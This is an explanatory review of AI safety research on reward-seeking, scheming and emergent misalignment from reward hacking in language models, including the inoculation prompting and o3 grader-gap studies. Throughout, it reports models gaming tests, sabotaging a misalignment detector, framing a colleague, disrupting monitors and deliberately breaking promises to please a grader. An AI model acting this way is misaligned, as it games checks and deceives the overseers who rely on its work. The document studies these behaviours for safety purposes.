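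Geodesic's learner has no representation of reward. The reward only sets the size of the updates. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) built a general argument on this role of reward. A "reward optimizer", in Turner's sense, reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning will not usually produce such agents, and that a reward function is the wrong kind of thing to express how good outcomes are. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens some of the agent's ways of thinking and acting.

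Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising a piece of litter and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it could press the button itself. But its training has strengthened decisions about rubbish, not buttons, so it has no obvious motive to do so. If it cares about rubbish, it has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that cares about pressing buttons.

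One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so the surviving agents should want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes and produced humans, who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, as the colour red did in Brown and Young's red-cross mazes.

Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy don't support the objection, because they assume the agent explores thoroughly. Such an agent would discover that a drug on the other side of the world is extremely rewarding, and travel there to take it. A real agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents don't explore that thoroughly.

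This is a strong argument against inferring that a system wants reward just because reward trained it, but a weaker basis for predicting whether it will. Turner asked why an untrained agent should start out thinking about reward any more than about the colour of the walls, and a robot that begins with random weights has no good reason to. However, before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. The 2022 essay mentions this case but does not analyse it.

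Turner has since accepted that if a model already has thoughts about reward, training can strengthen them, and now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022. Turner still predicts that standard training won't, on its own, produce a system that reliably chooses a higher score over a finished task and tries to influence the reward signal. In Turner's view, the many cases of reward hacking in current models don't refute this. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to do well, but it may have done so without caring about its score. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" could be using "reward" as shorthand for doing a good job.

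### Systems that do aim for reward

Turner later limited the essay's claims to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't use a model of the environment to plan. Some other systems choose their actions by searching for a high score, so the score is their target. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, looks ahead through possible moves and favours those with the best estimated chance of winning. A language model can do something similar if its developers have it write many answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest.

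Policy gradient methods can also produce a policy that adapts to reward after training ends. Suppose developers train a network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever, and will keep pulling it if someone later swaps the two. Now suppose the developers swap the levers repeatedly during training and show the network its recent rewards. It can learn to switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls, and it will keep doing this with its weights frozen. The training algorithm produces this reward-tracking policy without doing any planning.

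So the type of algorithm doesn't determine whether the trained system will pursue reward. The lever network can see its payouts, which makes reward easier for it to pursue than for most language models. A language model usually doesn't see its score while writing an answer, so to seek reward it would have to infer what the grader rewards from what it knows about its training.

### Which motives does training select?

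Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a framework that covers both Turner's rubbish-collecting robot and a system that seeks reward. It describes an AI system's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A *motivation*, or "X-seeker", is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to X. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) recommends this vocabulary for describing language models, partly because it matches how training changes them.

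Mallen's main example is a coding agent whose reward adds the number of tests its program passes to a score from a reward model. We can draw the causes and effects as a chain:

actions → passed tests and a good score → reward → influence after deployment → long-term results

We judge how well a motive will do in training by finding its target on the chain and asking whether pursuing that target also leads to selection. Three kinds of motive can do as well as possible.

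*Fitness-seekers* want selection itself or something just before it in the causal chain. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker. Another is the influence-seeker, which wants to keep its influence over the deployed system. The two can behave differently if developers, as a test, openly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker accepts even if it knows that the developers will then train the tendency away, while the influence-seeker declines and so keeps its motive hidden.

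*Schemers* want some long-term outcome, such as a world full of paperclips. They earn reward in training to gain the influence they need to bring it about. After deployment, they are likely to seek long-term power, which helps with almost any such goal. Mallen notes that they may do slightly worse in training than fitness-seekers, because they sometimes have reason to risk not being selected in order to pursue their goal another way, such as by secretly copying their weights elsewhere.

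*Kludges* are collections of narrower motives that together produce high reward. The coding agent might want to pass tests when there are tests and to please the reader when there is a reader, without having any wider aim. Its behaviour in a new situation depends on which motives apply there, and it may not act very purposefully.

When the reward has flaws, an agent that wants what the developers want does not earn the maximum reward. Suppose 3 of 100 tests contain mistakes and accept only wrong answers. An agent that wants to write correct code passes 97, while a reward-seeker, a schemer or a suitable kludge passes all 100. Developers can correct the tests. They can also use inoculation prompting, which changes the agent's instructions in training to permit what the reward encourages, so that following instructions no longer lowers the agent's reward.

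Some motives lead to high reward only if the agent pursues them in a particular way. An agent might want the log files to show a high reward. If it can raise that number only by passing more tests, it also raises the reward used in training, and training strengthens the motive. If it learns to edit the files without affecting the reward used in training, the edits bring it no reward. A motive that training strengthens in a weak agent can therefore stop increasing reward in a more capable one.

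### What the starting point adds

Several motives can earn the maximum reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which one the learner ends up with. Mallen compares the problem to Bayesian inference, where evidence updates a prior probability. Selection corresponds to the evidence, and everything else that makes a motive more or less likely corresponds to the prior. In Geodesic's model, the advantage corresponds to selection and the initial probabilities to the prior.

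The considerations Mallen collects point in several directions:

- Language models keep many habits from the text they first learned to predict, though more reinforcement learning should weaken this effect.
- There are many possible long-term goals, and nearly all of them would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more numerous than fitness-seekers.
- One general motive may take fewer of the network's weights to represent than a separate motive for every task.
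- Narrow habits are quick to use. A schemer has to reason about why it should cooperate today, and a fitness-seeker can skip that step.
- A schemer that does nothing but earn reward throughout training may lose its unused long-term goal and become a reward-seeker.
- Developers describe the motives they intend in documents and examples, which may make those motives more likely from the start.

These arguments are informal, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh them against each other. The counting argument is especially hard to use because its result depends on how finely one divides up goals. For example, the mouse might want cheese, protein or an end to hunger, and these could be counted as one goal or several.

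Developers also test a model before they release it and may retrain it if they dislike what they find, so selection depends on more than the training reward. If plain reward-seeking leads a model to misbehave when a test gives it the chance, that motive is no longer among the fittest, and testing can remove it. Testing can also leave in place motives that do well in training but that the model hides during tests.

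In 2026 Mallen wrote that the original account had understated the importance of reflection. A system that can reflect on its own motives may change them, and this could matter more than selection during training. Mallen compares AI systems to humans, whose motives owe much to culture as well as evolution. Once AI systems can remember, keep learning and exchange ideas with each other after deployment, their motives may drift for reasons that don't appear in any reward function. The selection model is therefore most useful for systems that don't yet do much of this.

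### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

In a 2022 aside, Turner described one way reward-seeking could gain an edge. If an agent trains on mazes and sonnets, each task strengthens the narrow skills it needs, but both could strengthen thoughts about reward. *Physics of RL* expresses this idea in equations.

In its model, the system attempts each task in one of two ways. It either seeks reward by reasoning about how the grader works and acting accordingly, or relies on *local skill*, meaning whatever works in that environment. Reward-seeking becomes more common wherever it currently earns more reward than local skill. Both approaches improve with use, at different speeds, and either can eventually reach a perfect score. What the system learns in one environment also carries over to similar ones.

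With a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out earning more and local skill doesn't improve too quickly, or if it starts level and improves fast enough to soon take the lead. If local skill becomes good enough before then, the two approaches end up earning the same and the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears, even if training goes on forever.

Adding environments strengthens whatever carries over between them. In the case that *Physics of RL* examines most closely, reward-seeking starts out earning more reward, and with enough variety it becomes dominant even from a very low starting probability. The boundary between where it does and doesn't become dominant is close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic, so each tenfold fall in the starting probability requires multiplying the number of environments by about the same factor. Simulations in which environments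 differed in difficulty and similarity gave the same general result, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as local skill.

The result depends mostly on those two conditions. Thinking about the grader takes time, and it may add little if the system still needs local skill to act on its conclusions. One reader of the post suggested that training might then just improve the local skill. The model also assumes that improvements in one approach don't help the other, which *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic. It keeps the assumption because reward-seeking would win out more easily if it could make use of local skill.

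Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, offers a more developed theory. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They worked out the mathematics and tested the framework on real training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

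Suppose developers have a fixed budget of 10,000 updates. If they divide these evenly among 10 environments, the habits specific to each environment get 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, those habits get only 10. A strategy that works in every environment and carries over perfectly between them gets all 10,000 in both cases. Adding environments without adding computing power therefore reduces training for the narrow habits but not for the general strategy.

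A common remedy is to vary the training, for example by moving the coin in CoinRun, which makes it harder for a system to succeed with a shortcut that works in only a few places. If the prediction is right, the same variety would favour a motive that works wherever there is a grader, such as pleasing the grader. Adding more environments can't expose that motive if every one of them has a grader that rewards it.

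Other strategies besides reward-seeking also work across many tasks. Arithmetic does, as another reader of *Physics of RL* observed, and so does carefully working out what a user wants. Where graders reward exactly what users want, trying to help will get as much reward as trying to score well, and the outcome will again depend on which the system was more likely to do at the start. *Physics of RL* proposes building language models with known advantages and starting probabilities to test whether the equations hold. Researchers have already measured reward-seeking in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, but measuring how much a model seeks reward doesn't by itself show which of these pressures produced the behaviour.

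## Reward hacking in coding tasks: the same scores, different lessons

Geodesic's simple learner could earn the same reward with the goal of helping or the goal of getting a high score. Researchers can test for something similar in a language model by keeping the scoring fixed and changing another part of the training. Anthropic came close to such a test in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). Its models learned to cheat on programming tasks, and whether they then misbehaved elsewhere depended heavily on how the training prompt described the cheating.

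Such cheating is still common. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' own reports on recent frontier models describe it.

### From cheating to sabotage

In the coding tasks, the model writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes automated tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose real tasks from the development of Claude because they had loopholes that let a model make the testing software report success even if its program didn't work.

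The researchers told the model about these loopholes either by putting hints in the training prompt or by first training it on invented articles and papers that described the hacks, a technique called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. In both cases, they trained the model on the coding tasks with reinforcement learning.

They then looked for misbehaviour that the coding reward had never encouraged. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, list six evaluations from the study, which they later reused:

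- everyday questions, such as how to make money quickly, that a misaligned model may answer harmfully
- questions about AI alignment
- questions about the model's goals
- an offer to help the model escape, written in a simple cipher
- "monitor disruption", where the model can interfere with a system that would detect misalignment
- "frame colleague", where the model can gain influence by inventing evidence against a human co-worker

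Misbehaviour rose sharply on all the evaluations when the model learned to hack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model considered harmful goals and cooperated with imagined bad actors. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

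Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues showed it earlier in 2025, when models they had trained on examples of insecure code gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In Anthropic's study, the narrow fault came from reinforcement learning in which the reward depended only on passing tests.

The researchers also tried a standard remedy, further training on human preferences about chat answers. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

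### Giving the model permission

Developers can leave the scoring unchanged and use inoculation prompting, which permits the hacking in the training prompt. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the technique in October 2025. In one, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage a model from writing programs that work only on the test cases by asking for such programs during training and dropping the request afterwards.

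MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning by adding a sentence to the training prompt that presented hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but emergent misalignment fell by 75% to 90% in evaluations that used each test's usual prompt, without the added sentence. Anthropic has since started using the technique to train Claude.

Telling models not to hack had the opposite effect. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization* (Jose, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding that these models learned to hack later in training but ended up more misaligned.

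Geodesic's update rule, probability times advantage, shows how one scoring rule could have both effects. Suppose a model has a 95% tendency to obey its instructions and a 5% tendency to break rules when that raises its score. Honest programs pass the tests 20% of the time, and a hack always passes.

| Training prompt | Reward for obeying | Reward for breaking rules | Update to obeying | Update to breaking rules |
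|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids hacking | 0.2 | 1 | −0.038 | +0.038 |
| Asks for hacking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the prompt forbids hacking, only the tendency to break rules produces hacks, so rewarding hacks strengthens that tendency. When the prompt asks for hacking, an obedient model hacks too, so disobedience no longer earns more reward than obedience. These figures are invented, and a real model doesn't divide neatly into two tendencies, but the calculation matches the direction of Anthropic's results. In terms of the behavioral selection model, the prompt changes which motives lead to reward.

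MacDiarmid and colleagues explain the effect through associations the model learned from the text it was first trained on. If that text links cheating with malice, learning to cheat makes the model more malicious in general, and telling the model that cheating is allowed breaks the link. In the other founding paper, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change overall. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt telling it to always speak Spanish. Afterwards, it answered English questions in English, but in capitals.

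### Does the prompt make it a different learning problem?

A language model's prompt is part of the state, so changing the prompt changes the learning problem. Hacking when the prompt allows it is therefore an action in a different state from hacking when the prompt forbids it, and practising one may not teach the model the same lesson as practising the other. The prompt also affects what the model tries. Golechha and colleagues found that models learned to hack soonest when the prompt encouraged it, so two runs with the same reward function but different prompts can receive different sequences of rewards.

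The two runs therefore pose somewhat different learning problems, but the experiment is still a good test of how much someone could learn from the reward alone. The scoring code runs the tests and returns a number, and it doesn't use the sentence about hacking. An auditor who read only this code would see no difference between the two runs. To predict which model would go on to sabotage research, the auditor would also need to read the prompts and know what the model had already learned to associate with cheating.

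Hu and colleagues propose another method, GRAFT, that also keeps the prompt fixed. It uses a monitor to detect hacks during training but doesn't lower their scores. Instead, it confines the updates from those hacks to a designated set of parameters, which the developers remove at the end. In small models, removing these parameters could prevent hacking, including hacks the monitor couldn't detect, while the models still learned the intended task. Here, too, an auditor couldn't tell from the scoring code what the finished model had learned.

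A more serious objection is that inoculation may only tie the bad behaviour to the training prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) trained models on examples of reward hacking under one ordinary system prompt and tested them under another. Changing the prompt was enough to substantially reduce emergent misalignment, although neither prompt mentioned hacking. An inoculation prompt also lost most of its effect when they varied its wording across the training examples. They conclude that in at least some experiments, part of inoculation's benefit comes from the mismatch between training and test prompts, but they can't say how much.

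Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples, and each result came from a single run. Anthropic's other result also suggests that the absence of the training prompt from the evaluations doesn't fully explain the effect, because the prompt that forbade hacking was absent too, yet training with it increased misbehaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides more direct evidence. It found that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, a larger reduction than placebo prompts achieved, and that some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test.

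### Fixes that leave triggers behind

Ordinary tests can miss misbehaviour that depends on a prompt resembling the model's training data. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such cases by adding reminders of the training data to test prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when they asked it to answer in a template that looked like code. These answers weren't about programming, so the template had brought back the broad misbehaviour.

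Inoculation also left triggers that could bring the unwanted behaviour back. In one experiment, the training data included answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When a particular formatting instruction was present, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, while seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had initially worked. A prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

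In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was inoculated against insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models misbehaved under harmless prompts, such as a request for a truth-seeking AI. The same prompts didn't cause misbehaviour in the original model or in models trained on secure code. A developer who didn't know about these triggers would have little reason to test for them.

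These results all came from supervised fine-tuning, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has just written, and Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. They then measured misalignment on unrelated questions, with the inoculation prompt present.

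| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | With reasoning deleted but its empty tags left in | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | With reasoning | 3.1% |

Both features of Anthropic's training seem to help, but neither removes the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed most of the improvement even without the reasoning, so the format or wording of the answers must explain part of it. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

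Anthropic had also tried a version closer to these experiments, in which the researchers took finished transcripts, added permission to hack, and trained a model to imitate them. That model did become misaligned, especially on agentic tests. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that inoculation works better for reward hacking than for behaviour more strongly linked to malice, such as imitating Hitler. They didn't run reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how many hidden triggers Anthropic's method leaves.

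### Teaching the same idea through documents

Developers can't write a suitable prompt for every loophole in advance. They might instead try to teach a model, before reinforcement learning begins, that cheating in a flawed training task doesn't make it a bad system. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs*.

They began by reproducing Anthropic's main result. They took 103 programming problems and made their tests incorrect, so that a correct program would fail and only a hack would reliably pass. The prompt hinted at possible hacks. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation prompts became more misaligned. Models trained with inoculation prompts also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat.

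Jose and Stastny then generated about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws. After training on them, the model spoke favourably of hacking, defended this view in debate and expressed stronger approval of its own hacked answers. But reinforcement learning still made it misaligned. The four runs that started from this model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an overall misalignment scale, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five hacking runs without the documents or inoculation.

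The documents caused part of this difference. Before any reinforcement learning, they raised the model's score on the monitor-disruption test from about 0 to 0.9, for reasons Jose and Stastny can't fully explain. Leaving that test out makes it easier to see what changed during reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
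| Ordinary Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

Learning to hack raised the second model's score four times as much. When that model trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed, its score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from the hacking.

The documents and the inoculation prompt contained much the same idea but affected the model differently. With the prompt, the model saw permission to hack each time it hacked. The documents changed what the model would say about hacking without necessarily changing how learning to hack affected it. Inoculation prompts could still protect the model trained on the documents, although one stating only that hacking was acceptable worked unreliably.

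Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 other documents claiming that reward-hacking AI systems tend to judge actions by their consequences. Ordinary Llama showed no such link. After training on the documents and then learning to hack, the model gave consequence-based reasons for its ethical judgements much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone.

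The study used one model and one set of tasks, and the documents contained about 200 million tokens, far fewer than a model sees in pretraining. A larger or more specific collection might work better. Even so, anyone who had asked the model for its opinion of hacking would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the documents had protected it.

### Models that hack without becoming malicious

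Other teams have had trouble reproducing the spread from hacking to broad misbehaviour.

| Study | Models | How they learned about the hacks | Tasks | Later misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Prompts or documents | Real tasks from Claude's development | Rose on every evaluation |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompts, with or without documents | 103 problems with incorrect tests | Rose, unless inoculation prompts prevented it |
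| Golechha and colleagues | OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS, 7 to 120 billion parameters | Prompts, documents or both | Programming contest problems with three possible hacks | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | By trial and error | Varied software tasks with many possible hacks | Almost none |

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that misbehaviour was concentrated in a few tests. Two runs of the smallest OLMo model framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials, but gave misaligned answers to everyday questions only 2.5% and 3.5% of the time. The researchers used a stricter grader than Anthropic's because the original often mistook confused answers from small models for malicious ones, so their rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

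Golechha and colleagues' test of inoculation was inconclusive. Models with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two evaluations, the reverse of Anthropic's result. But in a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions. The test also used a penalty that discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. In other runs, models under a stronger penalty often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly, but then cheated. These models showed less misalignment, which could mean they had less or that it was harder to detect.

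Yudelson and Ivanov got the clearest negative result, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Their models hacked often, and GPT-OSS 120B frequently wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Misalignment scores on Anthropic's six evaluations stayed near zero, apart from some failures on monitor disruption that Kimi K2.5 had also shown before training. The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment with a prompt that called hacking terrible and evil. Hacking dipped briefly and recovered, and the models became no more misaligned. But the models never mentioned the new instruction, and they had already learned to hack before receiving it, whereas Anthropic's models had the prohibition while they were learning.

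The two models are capable of emergent misalignment, since both developed it after supervised training on insecure code. One possible explanation is that nobody had taught them about hacks beforehand. Documents about reward hacking might lead a model to treat many separate tricks as one kind of bad behaviour. Anthropic also found misalignment without documents, but the hints in its prompts could have had a similar effect. Another possible explanation is that GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 had already been through their makers' full training, which might have weakened any link between cheating and malice.

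Training a model on a wider variety of hacks could make misalignment more or less likely. Golechha and colleagues expect more variety to produce more misalignment, because a model that can't memorise a few tricks has to learn something general. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model that learns a few tricks may come to see itself as a cheat, while one that learns many only learns techniques. Neither team has tested this by changing the variety alone. The published results may also make the effect look more common than it is, since one reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several unpublished failed attempts.

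The reward had still taught their models to hack more often on new tasks, especially programming tasks and ones where it was obvious how to raise the score. In one maze test, a model could search the computer's files and find the code that calculated its reward. Models exploited this code the few times they found it, but they usually didn't look very hard. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had probably learned a collection of useful tricks, with only a weak general drive to seek reward.

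## OpenAI's o3 checkpoints: testing whether a model follows its grader

A coding model whose goal is to satisfy its grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend will submit the same program whenever the grader rewards the intended one. Yudelson and Ivanov had to rely on behaviour in tasks with loopholes to judge how strongly their models sought reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tried a more direct test on checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved partway through training. The researchers changed what the model believed about its grader and measured how much the model's behaviour changed.

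They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scoring system in a test or a monitor that watches a deployed model. By this definition, the boat in CoastRunners was not reward-seeking, because it scored well without representing a grader. A model may also seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat, so a measurement applies only to the kind of task it was taken on.

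### Why not put the belief in the prompt?

The simplest test is to tell the model what its grader rewards and see what it does. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

But models often recognise such tests. One reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so its answer looked loyal even though its stated reason was the grader's approval. GPT-5.5 also thought a conflict between grader and user was a test, and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

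Reading a model's reasoning is not enough either. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about it. Newer models' reasoning may be even less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the models the company has tested that are best able to control what their visible reasoning contains.

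### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, the technique Anthropic had used to teach models about reward hacks. Their version has five steps.

1. Choose a feature with two mutually exclusive options. One of their three features was whether Python code builds a list with a for-loop or with a *list comprehension*, which does the same job in a single line. The others were single or double quotation marks, and whether code handles errors or stops when it meets one.
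2. Choose an authority to set against the grader. The options were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law.
3. Generate about 4,600 documents in which the grader prefers one option, and as many in which the other authority prefers the opposite. They include style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. None describes an AI system acting on the preferences, since the model might simply imitate it.
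4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their account for OpenAI's blog, define the *grader gap* as the difference between the two copies. For comprehensions, with users as the other authority, it is

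grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops − rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions

Here are some made-up rates of comprehensions for three models:

| Model | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Mostly follows users | 35% | 75% | −40 points |
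| Follows neither | 60% | 60% | 0 |

If fine-tuning makes both copies use comprehensions more often, the two rates rise together and most of the effect cancels out in the gap between them. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because a model that gives equal weight to both authorities would also produce it.

If the documents said only that the grader likes comprehensions, and the model started using more of them, we couldn't tell whether it was trying to please the grader or had inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an invented EU regulation required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and used comprehensions. Behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the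 test couldn't identify which one a model had learned to please. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences blocks this inference.

For most results, the researchers measure the gap in log-odds instead of percentage points, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move:

log-odds gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Rates of 80% and 30% give a gap of 2.2. Rates of 99% and 90% give 2.4, although they are only 9 points apart.

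### The gap grew during o3's training

The four checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, covering every pair of authorities, all three features and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these involved a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitor, but only the style of the code counted.

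On average, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities widened in the grader's favour from the first checkpoint to the last. The researchers estimated the probability of an increase at 1.000 in each case, to three decimal places. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, though they could also have grown if training had just made the model more likely to follow whatever its documents described.

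The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises, where the probabilities ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. In one set of tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the contents of the documents more often in their reasoning, which could make them look more attentive to the grader. To check this, the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The probability that the average gap still grew was at least 0.997 for each grader pair. But on the ten added sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's answers, leaving few for the comparison.

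Another possibility is that the later checkpoints found some documents easier to believe. A program that checks quotation marks is more plausible than a company's leadership with strong views on them, and this difference might have more effect on a model with more experience of graders. When the researchers asked checkpoints to rate the documents' realism, the late one rated them slightly lower for every authority. They treat this as only weak evidence against the explanation, because a model's ratings may not reflect what it absorbed in fine-tuning.

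### Keeping a promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a program, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks no matter what and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

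| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both late copies had learned from thousands of documents that one authority valued honesty. The copy that learned this about the leadership broke its promise about as often as the late checkpoint had before fine-tuning, while the copy that learned it about the grader nearly stopped breaking its promise. The late checkpoint may therefore have already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

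In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, a late checkpoint recalled that the leadership considers any broken commitment a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests, decided to make the promise and break it, and called this plan "explicit deception".

The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in regulatory reports. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour but a large effect on the late checkpoint's.

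Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI had studied the same training run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They report that successful reward hacking remained very rare in training, and that the model gave no misaligned answers on two of the evaluations from Anthropic's reward-hacking study. So the model's growing sensitivity to the grader probably didn't come from being rewarded often for cheating, and it appeared without the broad malice that Anthropic found.

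### Checks on models with known motives

The o3 checkpoints' goals weren't known in advance, so Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models where the answer was known. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to satisfy the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, each version favoured the authority it was trained to satisfy. The version trained to satisfy the grader had a grader gap of 81 points against users.

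On three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame the training rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. Training still moved the gap towards users on all four sets, so the change in the gap after training is better evidence than whether the gap is positive or negative.

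The second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests.

| Model | Average grader gap before training | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions and average the grader's results against the other three authorities. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5.

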